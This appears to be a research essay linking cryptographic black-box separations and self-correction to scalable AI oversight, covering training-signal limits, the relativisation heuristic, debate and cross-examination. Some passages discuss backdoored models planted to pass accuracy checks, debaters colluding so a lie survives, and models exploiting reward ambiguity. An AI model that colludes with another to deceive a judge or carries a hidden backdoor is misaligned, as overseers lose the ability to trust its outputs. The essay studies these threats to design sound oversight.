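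The same distinction matters for results about efficiency. Holenstein and Sinha, in *Constructing a Pseudorandom Generator Requires an Almost Linear Number of Calls*, prove that a fully black-box construction of a pseudorandom generator must call the one-way function at least on the order of n/log n times, where n is the length of the function's input. Reingold and colleagues have a weakly black-box construction that calls it once. (If one-way functions exist, theirs ignores the function it was given and builds a generator from a real one.)

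Some separations do not even rule out all fully black-box reductions. *EFI Pairs Without One-Way Puzzles* (2026), which separates two quantum primitives, covers only reductions whose access to the oracle falls within a stated class. The first thing to check in a claim that one tool "cannot be built" from another is which algorithms may query each oracle.

### A helper and a breaker

Collision-resistant hash functions exist in Impagliazzo and Rudich's world, so that world cannot be used to show that one-way permutations are too weak to build them. A hash function compresses long inputs into short outputs, so many inputs must share an output. It is collision-resistant if no efficient algorithm can find two inputs with the same output. This property is useful when, for example, someone signs a long document by signing its short hash. If a forger could find two documents with the same hash, a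 signature on one would also be valid for the other.

Simon (1998), in *Finding collisions on a one-way street*, separated collision-resistant hashing from one-way permutations by adding an oracle whose only job is to break hash functions. Many later separations follow this recipe, which uses two oracles. A helper supplies the weak tool and a breaker attacks the strong one. Çakan, Khurana and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cryptographic Futility of Non-Collapsing Measurements*, state what one has to prove:

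1. Using the helper, one can build a version of the weak tool that stays secure against efficient attackers who may query both oracles.
2. For every version of the strong tool built from the helper, some efficient attacker who queries both oracles breaks it.

Now suppose a fully black-box reduction from the weak tool to the strong one exists. We build the weak tool from the helper and apply G to get the strong tool. By the second property, some efficient attacker breaks this strong tool. S then breaks the weak tool by querying that attacker. But S and the attacker together form one efficient algorithm that queries only the helper and the breaker, which contradicts the first property.

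In Simon's case, the helper is a random function or permutation f, and the breaker is a collision finder that defeats every hash function. It takes the description of any circuit C, which may query f, picks a random input x, and returns x with a random input x′ that gives the same output. If C compresses 100 bits to 50, a typical output has about 2⁵⁰ inputs, so x′ almost certainly differs from x.

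It is less obvious that f remains one-way, since an attacker might submit a circuit designed so that a collision reveals the input z that f maps to a given y. Çakan and colleagues give a simplified proof that such an attack can't work. They compare f with a second function that is identical except at z, where it takes a fresh random value. The second function doesn't help anyone find z from y, so an attacker who inverts f must be able to tell the two functions apart.

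Without the collision finder, the attacker can notice that one function has been swapped for the other only by querying z. With it, the attacker might also notice through the collisions. But the swap changes the collision finder's answer by at most three times as much as it changes the circuit's output on a random input, measured by how much the probability of any outcome can change. The circuit's output changes only if the circuit queries z. So if the collision finder helps noticeably, the attacker could instead have run the circuit on a random input and had a decent chance of seeing it query z, which is no easier than finding z by luck.

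These proofs are simpler when the construction cannot call the breaker. If a hash function could call the collision finder, the collision finder would have to break functions that depend on its own answers. Simon dealt with this problem, but many later proofs avoid it by denying the construction access to the breaker. According to *A Study of Separations in Cryptography* (Yerukhimovich, 2011), such proofs exclude only fully black-box reductions, because the attacker may no longer be efficient when it can query only the helper. Some proofs go further and tailor a different breaker to each construction. *No linear stretching of single-copy quantum pseudorandomness* (2026) gives a general method for converting separations in which the attacker has more access than the construction into standard one-oracle separations.

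### Proofs that use the code

Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one construction that their method did not cover, the identification scheme mentioned earlier. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The general technique translates the claim into a standard puzzle, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Each step in computing f becomes a small piece of the network, and the prover shows that a colouring exists without revealing it. The translation needs the circuit that computes f, and no such proof is possible if f is a random permutation that all parties can only query. Every function used in practice has a circuit, so the scheme works for those functions.

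The same technique has more important uses. Yerukhimovich notes that it was part of every method then known for turning trapdoor permutations into public-key encryption that stays secure even when an attacker can get other messages decrypted.

A protocol is zero-knowledge if a simulator can imitate the whole conversation without the prover's secret, so that even a cheating verifier learns nothing new from it. Simulators originally treated the cheating verifier as a black box that they could feed with messages and rewind. Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk proved that this approach fails for reliable protocols with a fixed number of rounds in which the honest verifier sends only random bits, unless the problem is so easy that the verifier could solve it alone. Boaz Barak's *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (2001) used the cheating verifier's code instead.

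In Barak's protocol, the prover first commits to a program without revealing it. The verifier then sends a random string, and the prover proves that either the original claim is true or the committed program predicts the string. An honest verifier's string is unpredictable, so a prover can succeed only if the claim is true. But the simulator has the cheating verifier's code, so it can commit to that code, which does predict the string. Barak therefore got past the barrier for zero-knowledge proofs. He did not build key agreement from one-way functions, although Reingold and colleagues saw his method as a possible way past separations of that kind.

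A security proof that uses the attacker's code is harder to apply to physical attackers. Pass, Tseng and Venkitasubramaniam point out in *Towards Non-Black-Box Lower Bounds in Cryptography* that a black-box proof applies to any physical device that breaks the system. If an attack relies on a person working with a computer, a proof that needs the attacker's code would need a short description of the person's brain.

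Amit Sahai and Brent Waters came closer to the original theorem by constructing public-key encryption, and therefore key agreement, from one-way functions plus indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator scrambles a program without changing what it computes. It is secure if, given two programs of the same size that compute the same function, nobody can tell which one was scrambled. In the Sahai–Waters scheme, Alice publishes an obfuscated program that encrypts messages under her secret key. Anyone can run it, but they can't extract the key.

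One-way functions and obfuscation together are not enough for a black-box construction of key agreement. Couteau, Farshim and Mahmoody observe in *Black-Box Uselessness* that Impagliazzo and Rudich's argument already implies this. The argument uses a world with a random oracle and a second oracle that solves any problem requiring a polynomial amount of memory. The second oracle can replace any program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that computes the same function. Two equivalent programs of the same size then become identical, which is perfect obfuscation, yet key agreement is impossible in this world. But this obfuscation works only for programs that do not query the random oracle. Sahai and Waters need to obfuscate a program that computes the one-way function, so they put the function's code inside it.

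Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg got around a different black-box separation in *Identity-Based Encryption from the Diffie–Hellman Assumption* (2017). Identity-based encryption lets people send an encrypted message to an email address, for example, using one short public key for the whole system. Yerukhimovich reports that Boneh and colleagues had shown that no black-box construction derives it from trapdoor permutations. Döttling and Garg base it on the difficulty of breaking Diffie–Hellman or of factoring. The sender does not know the recipient's individual key, so they send a scrambled circuit that encrypts the message once the recipient supplies that key. The circuit contains the code of the underlying encryption, which a black-box construction would not have. Their result does not show that every trapdoor permutation is enough, because it also relies on the structure of the Diffie–Hellman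 and factoring problems.

### Separations that cover more methods

If a known technique escapes a separation, one response is to let everyone in the oracle world use it. Brakerski, Katz, Segev and Yerukhimovich added an oracle that provides zero-knowledge proofs of any statement that one can check by querying f. This makes the encryption schemes based on trapdoor permutations possible in the oracle world. Key agreement from one-way functions remains impossible, at least for protocols in which Alice and Bob always agree on the key. Some other known non-black-box techniques fall outside this framework.

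*On Constructing One-Way Permutations from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Asharov and Segev, 2018) does something similar for obfuscation by letting the obfuscator accept programs that query f. In the paper's oracle world, an obfuscated program is a random-looking label. An evaluation oracle takes the label and an input, looks up the original program, and returns its output on that input. The Sahai–Waters construction works in this setting without f's code, so it counts as black-box here.

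Even so, Asharov and Segev showed that obfuscation and one-way functions do not give collision-resistant hashing in this framework. Their 2018 paper later showed the same for families of one-way permutations whose sets of inputs do not depend on the one-way function or the obfuscator. This condition is necessary, since Bitansky, Paneth and Wichs had built a family without it from the same two tools. The framework does not cover constructions that use the obfuscator's own code or rely on zero-knowledge proofs. Asharov and Segev left open whether one framework could cover both obfuscation and zero-knowledge.

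Çakan and colleagues extend the hashing result to constructions that run on quantum computers. Their separation also limits how one-shot signatures, which let the holder of a quantum key sign only one message, can be built. Shmueli and Zhandry had built these signatures from obfuscation and a specific assumption about noisy linear equations. The new separation shows that one-way permutations cannot replace that assumption in a construction that uses the obfuscator as a black box. *Lower Bounds for PIR with Preprocessing from Blackbox Cryptography* (2026) uses a single type of oracle that can supply random oracles, idealised algebraic groups and a strong form of obfuscation, so one proof rules out constructions from any of them.

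Pass and colleagues let the construction use the weak tool's code in any way, but still require S to treat the attacker as a black box. They need an extra assumption, for example that some real function stays one-way even for someone with a collision finder like Simon's. Suppose a hash function is built from this function, using its code in any way. The collision finder breaks the hash function, so S would invert the original function by querying the collision finder, which contradicts the assumption. This argument covers far more constructions than Simon's, but unlike his, it relies on an unproved assumption.

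### Combining tools that fail alone

Two tools may be enough to build a third together, even when black-box separations show that neither is enough alone. Couteau and colleagues give an example from identity-based encryption. In some schemes, users' secret keys get longer as their identities do, while a compact scheme keeps the keys short however long the identities are. Hashing each identity first with a collision-resistant hash function turns an ordinary scheme into a compact one, but neither the ordinary scheme nor the hash function is enough by itself for a black-box construction.

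They therefore define a stronger kind of negative result. A tool Q is black-box useless for a goal P if, for every other tool Z, whenever P has a black-box construction from Q and Z, it also has one from Z alone. Unlike ordinary separations, these results combine. If Q₁ and Q₂ are each useless for P, they are also useless together, because a construction from Q₁, Q₂ and Z implies one from Q₂ and Z, which implies one from Z alone.

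Impagliazzo and Rudich answered an easier question than whether one-way functions are useless for key agreement in this sense. Couteau and colleagues conjecture that the functions are useless, and prove it in special cases. One is when Alice and Bob exchange messages in a single round, as in Merkle-type protocols. Another is when they always agree on the key and one of them queries the one-way function only a fixed number of times, however long the key is.

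For the second case, the proof runs the eavesdropper's attack in the presence of Z. If Eve could efficiently sample runs of Alice at every stage, she would break the protocol. Since the protocol is secure, there must be a stage where she can't. The procedure leading up to that stage is therefore easy to run forwards and hard to reverse, and it uses only Z, so it gives a one-way function that can replace the original one. However, each stage may require a sampler that makes, say, the square of the previous number of queries. The total is still polynomial after a fixed number of stages, but it may not be after n stages.

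For collision-resistant hashing they conjecture the opposite, that one-way functions help. Simon's theorem would still hold, but some Z would be too weak for hashing by itself and strong enough with a one-way function added.

Occasionally one attack works against every oracle, so there is no need to consider combinations one by one. *Impersonating Quantum Secrets over Classical Channels* (Qian and Zhandry, 2026) gives such an attack on quantum money, banknotes made of quantum states that anyone can verify but only the bank can issue. The attack works when the verifier makes only ordinary queries, not queries in superposition.

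In a classical version of the argument, Alice has an n-bit secret and keeps exchanging messages with Bob while Eve listens. Each message either reveals something about the secret or is nearly independent of it, given what Eve has already heard. The secret has only n bits, so the messages can't keep revealing new information about it forever. If Eve listens long enough and picks a random moment, she can usually choose a substitute secret that fits the conversation and use it for the next few messages without Bob noticing. Qian and Zhandry prove a quantum version in which Eve forges Alice's quantum state.

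No black-box construction of quantum money from any combination of tools can therefore have a verifier that makes only ordinary queries. The result also covers many techniques that use the code of one tool inside another, since the oracle can supply the combined tool. It does not rule out quantum money whose verifier queries the tools in superposition, and such money is known to be secure relative to some oracle.

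## Stating a separation for an AI training signal

A black-box separation has a weak tool, a strong tool, a class of procedures that might build the strong tool from the weak one, and a world in which all those procedures fail. All four have counterparts in AI oversight, and researchers have started to ask for results of this kind. One open problem in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, is to find tasks we want AI to do in practice on which a prover–verifier system provably can't guarantee safety.

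| Part of the argument | Key agreement from one-way functions | AI oversight | Example worked out below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tool | A one-way function | A training signal with a stated accuracy | A program that is right on 99% of inputs |
| Strong tool | Key agreement | A guarantee, with its error rate and the inputs it covers | The right answer on every input, with a tiny chance of error |
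| Construction | A protocol that queries the function | A training or oversight procedure that queries the signal | A corrector that queries the program |
| Proof | Turns any successful eavesdropper into an inverter | Shows that if the guarantee failed, the signal would be worse than assumed | Counts the program's errors |
| What it must cover | Every function and every attacker | Every model and judge that meet the assumption | Every program that is right on 99% of inputs |
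| World that rules it out | One-way functions exist but Eve finds every key | The signal is as good as assumed but the guarantee fails | A random function with some values missing from the program |

The proof is simpler in the AI case because accuracy is only a count of errors, so a counting argument may be enough. A proof of one-wayness has to turn one attacker into another, because one-wayness is a claim about what attackers can compute.

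In a separation, the guarantee is possible in principle, but the given signal is too weak to provide it. Many impossibility results about alignment have a different form. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) mentions one from social choice theory, which shows that no method of combining people's preferences can satisfy several natural conditions on fairness and independence at once. A better signal would not help there, because the conditions conflict.

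### Correcting a program by querying it

Suppose a program P computes a function f correctly on 99% of inputs, but we don't know which ones. We want the right answer on every input, even one chosen by an adversary who knows where P fails. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) showed how to do this for a range of numerical functions using only queries to P, a method called self-correction.

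It is easiest to follow when f is linear, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 100, with arithmetic that wraps around at 101, and let f multiply its input by 37. Then f(20) is 33, the remainder when 740 is divided by 101. Suppose P wrongly outputs 5 on input 20 and is right on every other input.

To find f(20), we pick a random number r and compute P(20 + r) − P(r). If r is 50, we query P on 70 and 50, get 65 and 32, and subtract to get 33. This works because f is linear, so f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x), and neither query was 20. It goes wrong only if r is 0 or 20, since one of the queries is then 20.

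The same reasoning covers any linear function and any pattern of errors. Since r is uniformly random, so is x + r, and P is wrong on each with probability at most 1%. The difference is therefore wrong with probability at most 2%. We repeat this 15 times with a fresh r each time and take the most common answer. That answer can be wrong only if at least eight of the 15 differences are wrong, which happens with probability at most about one in seven billion. So 30 queries to P give an answer that is almost certainly right on any given input, even if P itself is right only on most inputs.

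This works only if P is a fixed function. A program with a memory could subtract one query from the other, work out that we want f(20), and adjust its answers. Each query on its own reveals nothing about x, so one precaution is to send the two queries to separate copies of P that can't communicate. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise et al., 2024) describes the same arrangement as a way to keep x private.

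We also have to know that P is right on 99% of inputs. If f is linear, we can partly check this without knowing any correct answers, by testing whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y) for random x and y. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026) state in *Lecture 12* that if the test fails on a fraction δ of pairs, and δ is below 2/9, then P agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction δ of inputs. But it may be the wrong linear function. For example, a program that multiplies by 38 instead of 37 always passes. To catch this error, we can also check that P's answer goes up by 37 when the input goes up by 1, which requires knowing one fact about f from outside the program. Warmbrand (2003) calls this a neighbour test in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

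### Why a random function can't be corrected

Now suppose f has no pattern at all. To build a bad case, we set P's answer to each input to a random 20-bit string. We then choose 1% of the inputs at random, give f a fresh random value on each of them, and let f equal P everywhere else. The result is a random function f and a program P that is right on at least 99% of inputs, as promised.

Let x be one of the chosen inputs. We drew f(x) independently of everything in P, so P's answers contain no information about it. Someone who queries P on every possible input and then computes for as long as they like still has only a one-in-a-million chance of guessing f(x), and can't tell that x is one of the bad inputs.

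This obstacle is stronger than the one in Baker, Gill and Solovay's proof, where the machine fails because it lacks the time to query every string. Here the program doesn't contain the missing value, so no procedure that relies only on queries to a 99%-accurate program can guarantee the right answer on every input for every task.

Correct labels help only on the inputs they cover. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) considers a random function with yes-or-no answers and a procedure that gets k labelled examples and q queries to a program. It shows that a learner with no program, but with on the order of k + q labelled examples, does just as well. This holds even if the program is perfect, as long as k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of inputs. Neither can do better than remembering the answers it has seen and guessing the rest.

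The two cases differ in how much we can learn from one value of f about the others. Two different linear functions agree on at most half of all inputs, so a program that is right on 99% of inputs can be close to only one of them, whereas two arbitrary functions can agree everywhere except at x. Linear functions thus work like an error-correcting code, in which valid messages are so different that a few errors can't turn one into another. In *Coherent functions and program checkers*, Yao uses "coherence" for the general property that a function's value at one point can be worked out from its values at others.

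Structure does not help if the signal is too inaccurate. Take two linear functions on bit strings that disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Let P match both functions where they agree, and match each one on half of the inputs where they disagree. P is then 75% accurate whichever function is the true one, and no number of queries to P can reveal which it is. With any fixed accuracy above 75%, the method above works with enough repetitions. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, in *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube*, also correct error rates of up to nearly a quarter, for a wider family of linear functions of bit strings.

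### Which tasks have enough structure

Self-correction works for much more than linear functions. Erata and colleagues cite Richard Lipton's result that, for a polynomial of degree d over a finite number system, d + 1 random queries are enough to recover its value at any point, provided d is not too large for the number system. Their system automatically searches for such relationships between a function's value at one point and its values at random points. With language-model agents proposing which queries to try, it found them for 64 of 80 scientific and machine-learning functions. An earlier version without the agents found the first known one for the sigmoid, a function that many neural networks use to turn a number into a probability.

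Other tasks probably can't be corrected like this. NP-complete problems, such as finding a large group of mutual friends, are the hardest problems in NP. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) proved in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* that if any of these problems had a self-corrector that picks all its queries in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly powerful complexity classes built on NP, and most complexity theorists doubt that it collapses.

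Goldwasser and colleagues apply self-correction to trained models. They imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from an outside company. The detector is 90% accurate, but the company has planted a backdoor so that it always clears certain people. Such a backdoor can be impossible to detect, yet in some cases the buyer can neutralise it without looking for it, by never relying on the model's answer to the input the buyer wants to classify.

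The trick from the linear example does not work directly when inputs are real numbers within some range, as a model's inputs often are, because arithmetic there does not wrap around. If inputs run from 0 to 100 and x is 90, adding an r of 50 gives 140, which is not a valid input. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a straight line through x so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly random. They extend the line through the model's answers at those points to estimate the answer at x, repeat this several times, and take the median.

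This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features. But small errors grow because the random points tend to lie far from x. Under their basic theorem, errors can grow by a factor of up to 20n for a model with n features. With 100 features, an error of 0.0001 on typical inputs could become 0.2 in the corrected answer. The method also assumes that the true answers are close to a linear function. They have a similar method for polynomials, but its errors can grow much faster.

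### Choices that change the result

A small change in the set-up can make a guarantee possible or impossible. For example, the definition of self-correction lets the corrector depend on f, so it could compute f directly and ignore P, much as some weakly black-box constructions don't use the tool they are given. To prevent this, Warmbrand requires the corrector to do something different from computing f, as its running time must show. For the same reason, Goldwasser and colleagues require their defence to take fewer resources than training a new model. In a separation, we can fix the procedure before choosing the task, so that the procedure can't have the answers built in.

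Who may query what also matters. Suppose f computes whether an unknown subset of the input's bits contains an odd number of ones. Cryptographers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from random examples if some of the labels are wrong. An algorithm that chooses which inputs to query can find it quickly, even from a program that makes some mistakes. So a training procedure that can put new questions to a judge may face different limits from one that receives a fixed set of labelled data, even if the labels are equally accurate.

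A guarantee for typical inputs is much weaker than one for every input. For the random function, we can be right on 99% of inputs by repeating P's answers, but no procedure can be expected to do noticeably better. If an adversary who knows P's errors chooses the inputs, P may be wrong every time. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the task. In related work that they discuss, Paul Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the task, but the input is then drawn at random. Results from one setting do not automatically carry over to the other.

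Some limits concern information and others concern computation. Unlimited computing power would not help with the random function, because the available information doesn't determine the missing values. Bogdanov and Trevisan's result applies only to efficient correctors, because anyone with unlimited time could solve an NP-complete problem without the program. A limit on computation usually rests on an unproved conjecture and might disappear if someone found a better algorithm.

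Finally, the procedure may be able to read the program's code. Suppose a program stores the correct value of a random function for every input, plus one extra line that overrides the answer on input 20. Queries will never reveal the stored value for 20, but anyone who reads the code can see it and delete the extra line. If a second program gave the same answers without storing the correct value anywhere, reading its code wouldn't help. Reading the code may also fail to help when the correct value is there. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues proved a similar negative result for defenders who can read the model, using obfuscation to hide what the code does.

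### Do worst cases matter for trained models?

The theorem that self-correction fails for random functions is about programs and queries. It applies to AI oversight only by analogy, and the analogy is weak in two places.

One difficulty is that AI guarantees are rarely precise. "The right answer on every input" has an exact meaning for multiplication by 37, but researchers are still looking for a suitable definition of honesty, which AISI lists as an open problem. The assumption that a judge is 99% accurate is also vague until we say which questions the figure covers. Self-correction needs accuracy on random inputs, but a random string of text is not a question. No one knows how to add a random r to a request for medical advice so that the answers to the new questions determine the answer to the original.

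The other is that nobody trains a model to compute a random function with errors in the worst possible places. Real tasks have patterns, and training tends to find them. General impossibility results often have little bearing on particular cases. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, but engineers still prove useful things about individual programs. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) contrasts such results with its own, which is about one task, screening an endless series of changes to an AI system. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in what the screen can observe, then whenever the rates of wrongly accepted changes add up to a finite total, the rates of correctly accepted changes do too.

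There is also some direct evidence that trained models are not worst cases. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) studies methods that make language models more accurate without outside supervision, sometimes matching fine-tuning on correct answers. It shows that these methods all search for behaviour that is easy to compress and in which the answers predict one another. No such method could work for a random function. Their success suggests that, on the tasks tried so far, a model's correct answers fit together better than its mistakes do. But these methods would not correct mistakes that also fit together, like those of the program that multiplies by 38.

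I think the objection is right about most ordinary errors, but it doesn't make worst-case results useless.

Suppose a proof that an oversight procedure is safe assumes only that the signal is 99% accurate. The proof would also apply to the random function, where we know the conclusion is false, so it must contain a mistake. A correct proof has to assume something more, perhaps that the task is close to linear or that the model's errors don't cluster on the inputs that matter. Others can test that extra assumption once it is stated.

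Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the model is accurate on average, which the buyer can check with only a few labelled examples, and that the true answers have a certain structure, which is often harder to check. They assume nothing else about the model, so their methods work whether its remaining errors are accidents or sabotage.

"Trained models are not worst cases" is an assumption of the same sort. It is doubtful when an attacker has planted a backdoor, since the attacker picks the worst model that still passes the accuracy check. It may also be doubtful without an attacker. AISI's agenda describes a problem called exploitable search, in which many solutions earn the same reward and a model might choose among them to pursue some other aim.

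Researchers can also use negative results to decide where to look next. Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem covers only correctors that choose all their queries in advance. Reingold and colleagues conclude from results of this type that procedures that choose each query based on earlier answers are the natural place to start.

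## Human judgement as an oracle: why one AI prover is not enough

In an interactive proof, the verifier can base each question on the prover's earlier answers. AI oversight is similar, with an AI model as the prover and a person or a simple program as the verifier. One prover is enough to settle very hard mathematical questions, but it is not enough in general when the claim depends on human judgement that the prover and verifier can access only through queries.

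### What one prover can prove

The verifier runs in polynomial time and can toss coins that the prover doesn't see. The prover has unlimited computing power. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim with probability above 2/3, and no prover may convince it of a false claim with probability 1/3 or more. Repeating the conversation makes both kinds of error as rare as we like.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gives an example. A prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it picked. The prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no clue and the prover is right only half the time. A false claim has about a one in a million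 chance of surviving 20 rounds.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and is probably much larger. Adi Shamir extended the algebraic technique of Fortnow and his co-authors to show that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The converse also holds, because a machine with polynomial memory can calculate the best prover's chance of convincing the verifier by going through all possible conversations one by one. So the problems with interactive proofs, a class called IP, are exactly those in PSPACE.

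The technique turns logical formulas into polynomials. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial gives the same results as the formula on 0s and 1s, but we can also evaluate it at other numbers. As in the self-correction example, we use the numbers from 0 to 100 and wrap around at 101. (This is a finite field, which means that we can also divide by anything except 0.)

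Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true in three of the four possible cases. If p(x, y) = x + y − xy, the claim is that the four values of p on 0s and 1s add up to 3. The verifier could easily check this alone, but with 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ cases. The prover therefore does the adding:

1. The prover adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the result, g(x) = x + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
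2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 50. Since g(50) = 51, the prover now has to show that p(50, 0) + p(50, 1) = 51.
3. The prover sends h(y) = p(50, y) = 50 − 49y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 51.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 20, and calculates p(50, 20) from the formula. It gets 80, which matches h(20).

Now suppose the prover claims that there are four true cases. The real g would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 2x + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so for at least 100 of the 101 possible values of x, the prover is left with another false claim to defend. The same happens with y. At the end, the verifier calculates p itself and discovers the lie, unless one of the two random numbers fell where the false line meets the real one. The chance of that is at most 2%, and a larger prime makes it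 smaller. With 100 variables there are 100 rounds, but the verifier still evaluates p only once.

PSPACE problems correspond to formulas like "there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that ...". Shamir's protocol handles "for every" by multiplying the two cases and "there is" by using the rule for "or", with extra steps to keep the polynomials from getting too complicated.

### Where a human judge breaks the method

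The protocol works only if the verifier can evaluate p at a random point in the last step. Let x now record whether a contract has an exclusion clause, and y whether it has a penalty clause. H(x, y) is a lawyer's verdict on the contract, with 1 for "fair" and 0 for "unfair". The lawyer can judge all four possible contracts, but the verifier needs H(50, 20), and no contract has x = 50.

We can extend the lawyer's four verdicts to a polynomial. Its value at (50, 20) is 22·H(0, 0) + 60·H(1, 0) + 30·H(0, 1) + 91·H(1, 1), again wrapping around at 101. No coefficient is zero, so the verifier needs all four verdicts to calculate the value. For contracts with 100 optional clauses, it would need 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts. A powerful prover could collect them and report the value, but the verifier could not check it.

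*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) notes that IP = PSPACE does hold relative to an oracle if the parties can also query a polynomial extension of it. A lawyer acting as the oracle can't provide that extension.

This shows only that one particular proof fails. Chang and colleagues ruled out any other proof by showing that, with probability 1, IP does not contain PSPACE relative to a random oracle.

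Suppose an oracle answers yes or no to every string of n bits, and the task is to decide whether the number of yes answers is odd. A machine with polynomial memory can do this by asking all 2ⁿ questions and tracking whether the count so far is odd or even. A polynomial-time verifier can ask only a tiny fraction of them. In a world where the number is odd, there is therefore some question q that the verifier hardly ever asks when talking to an honest prover. Flipping the answer to q gives a second world, where the number is even. There, a lying prover can behave exactly as the honest prover would in the first world, and the verifier can notice only if it asks q. If the verifier accepts the true claim with probability above 2/3 and asks q with probability below 1/3, it accepts the false claim with probability above 1/3, so it cannot be reliable in both worlds.

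Almost all worlds pair up like this, so every verifier fails in more than a third of them for each large enough n. The chance that a given verifier succeeds for every n is zero.

This result refuted the random oracle hypothesis, the conjecture that relationships between complexity classes that hold relative to almost every oracle also hold without one. IP equals PSPACE without an oracle, but the two differ relative to almost every oracle. Whether one prover is enough for AI oversight therefore depends on whether a human judge is more like a formula or an oracle.

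### The relativisation heuristic

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute treats human judges as oracles. Its published relativisation heuristic is a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. The team's reason is that we can't write people down as circuits or extend them to a finite field. Guan and colleagues' reason is that we don't know what future AI systems will be able to do.

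The same reasoning applies to other sources of information that we can query but not inspect. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the examples of a physician who assesses medical records and a laboratory test that measures whether a drug candidate binds to its target.

The alignment team has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result, and it accepts that someone may find a useful exception. It would welcome one, because techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. It also limits the heuristic to messy settings in which something like a human does the verifying. If a program can check the answers, other methods are available, such as training models to prove that their own answers are correct.

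Even where the heuristic applies, a result that relativises may not be useful. Giving everyone the same oracle is a way to model the limits of human intuition, but an AI model may have intuitions of its own that it can't explain to the judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the heuristic without these caveats, as do Guan and colleagues.

### How a second prover helps

Chang and colleagues describe a way of checking a long computation that works with any oracle, though very unreliably. Suppose a prover claims that a computation of about a million steps, some of which query a human, ends in "accept". The prover states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one half, asks for the memory contents at its midpoint, and repeats the process. After 20 rounds, one step is left, and the verifier checks it, asking the human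 one question if necessary.

In every round, if the claim is false, at least one of its two halves must be false, whatever the prover says about the midpoint, but the coin may pick the other half. The verifier is sure to find the lie only if the coin picks correctly 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million attempts. Chang and colleagues use this procedure to show that one prover reaches PSPACE relative to every oracle if the verifier only has to be right with probability barely above one half.

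Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, replaces the coin with an opponent. Suppose Alice claims that the computation accepts and Bob denies it. Alice states the memory contents at the midpoint, and Bob chooses which half to examine.

- If Alice is right, she tells the truth about every midpoint. Both halves are then correct, so it doesn't matter which one Bob chooses, and the last step passes the check.
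- If Alice is wrong, at least one half is false in every round. Bob chooses a false one each time, and the last step fails the check.

The honest debater always wins, and the judge asks the human at most one question. A computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory can take exponentially many steps, but repeatedly halving them leaves a single step after a polynomial number of rounds. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a debate. Debates can't go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins by trying every possible move one after another. The argument only requires the human to answer real questions, so DEBATE = PSPACE relative to every oracle.

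The alignment team's proof is shorter. A formula of the form "there is an x such that for every y ..." describes a game between two players. One debater picks the x's, the other picks the y's, and the judge evaluates the formula at the end. All the values are 0s and 1s, so any call to the lawyer in the formula is about a contract that could exist.

The proof assumes that Bob wants to expose Alice's lies and can recognise a false half. Chen and colleagues object that real models may not meet these conditions, since debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. If Alice and Bob collude, Bob can keep choosing a true half and let the lie pass. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, even a truthful debater may be unable to find the flaw in a long argument.

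### Stronger proof systems

The alignment team lists two more classes for which the usual proof system fails relative to an oracle and competing provers can replace it.

| Problems covered | Enough without an oracle | Enough relative to any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE: solvable with polynomial memory | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP: a proposed solution may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time | Two provers who can't communicate | Two competing provers who can query each other |
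| RE: some program would eventually confirm a "yes" answer, with no limit on time | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers with pointers into an unlimited memory |

In the usual proof system for NEXP, the verifier questions two provers separately and compares their answers. This method also depends on finite fields, and Chang and colleagues showed that it fails relative to a random oracle.

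The replacement is cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020. Suppose Alice claims to have a valid timetable with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, which is too long for her to show anyone. Bob can question her repeatedly, and she answers each question without remembering the others. She can't adjust her answers to fit earlier ones, so she has to commit to the whole timetable in advance. If two entries clash, Bob finds them and shows them to the judge.

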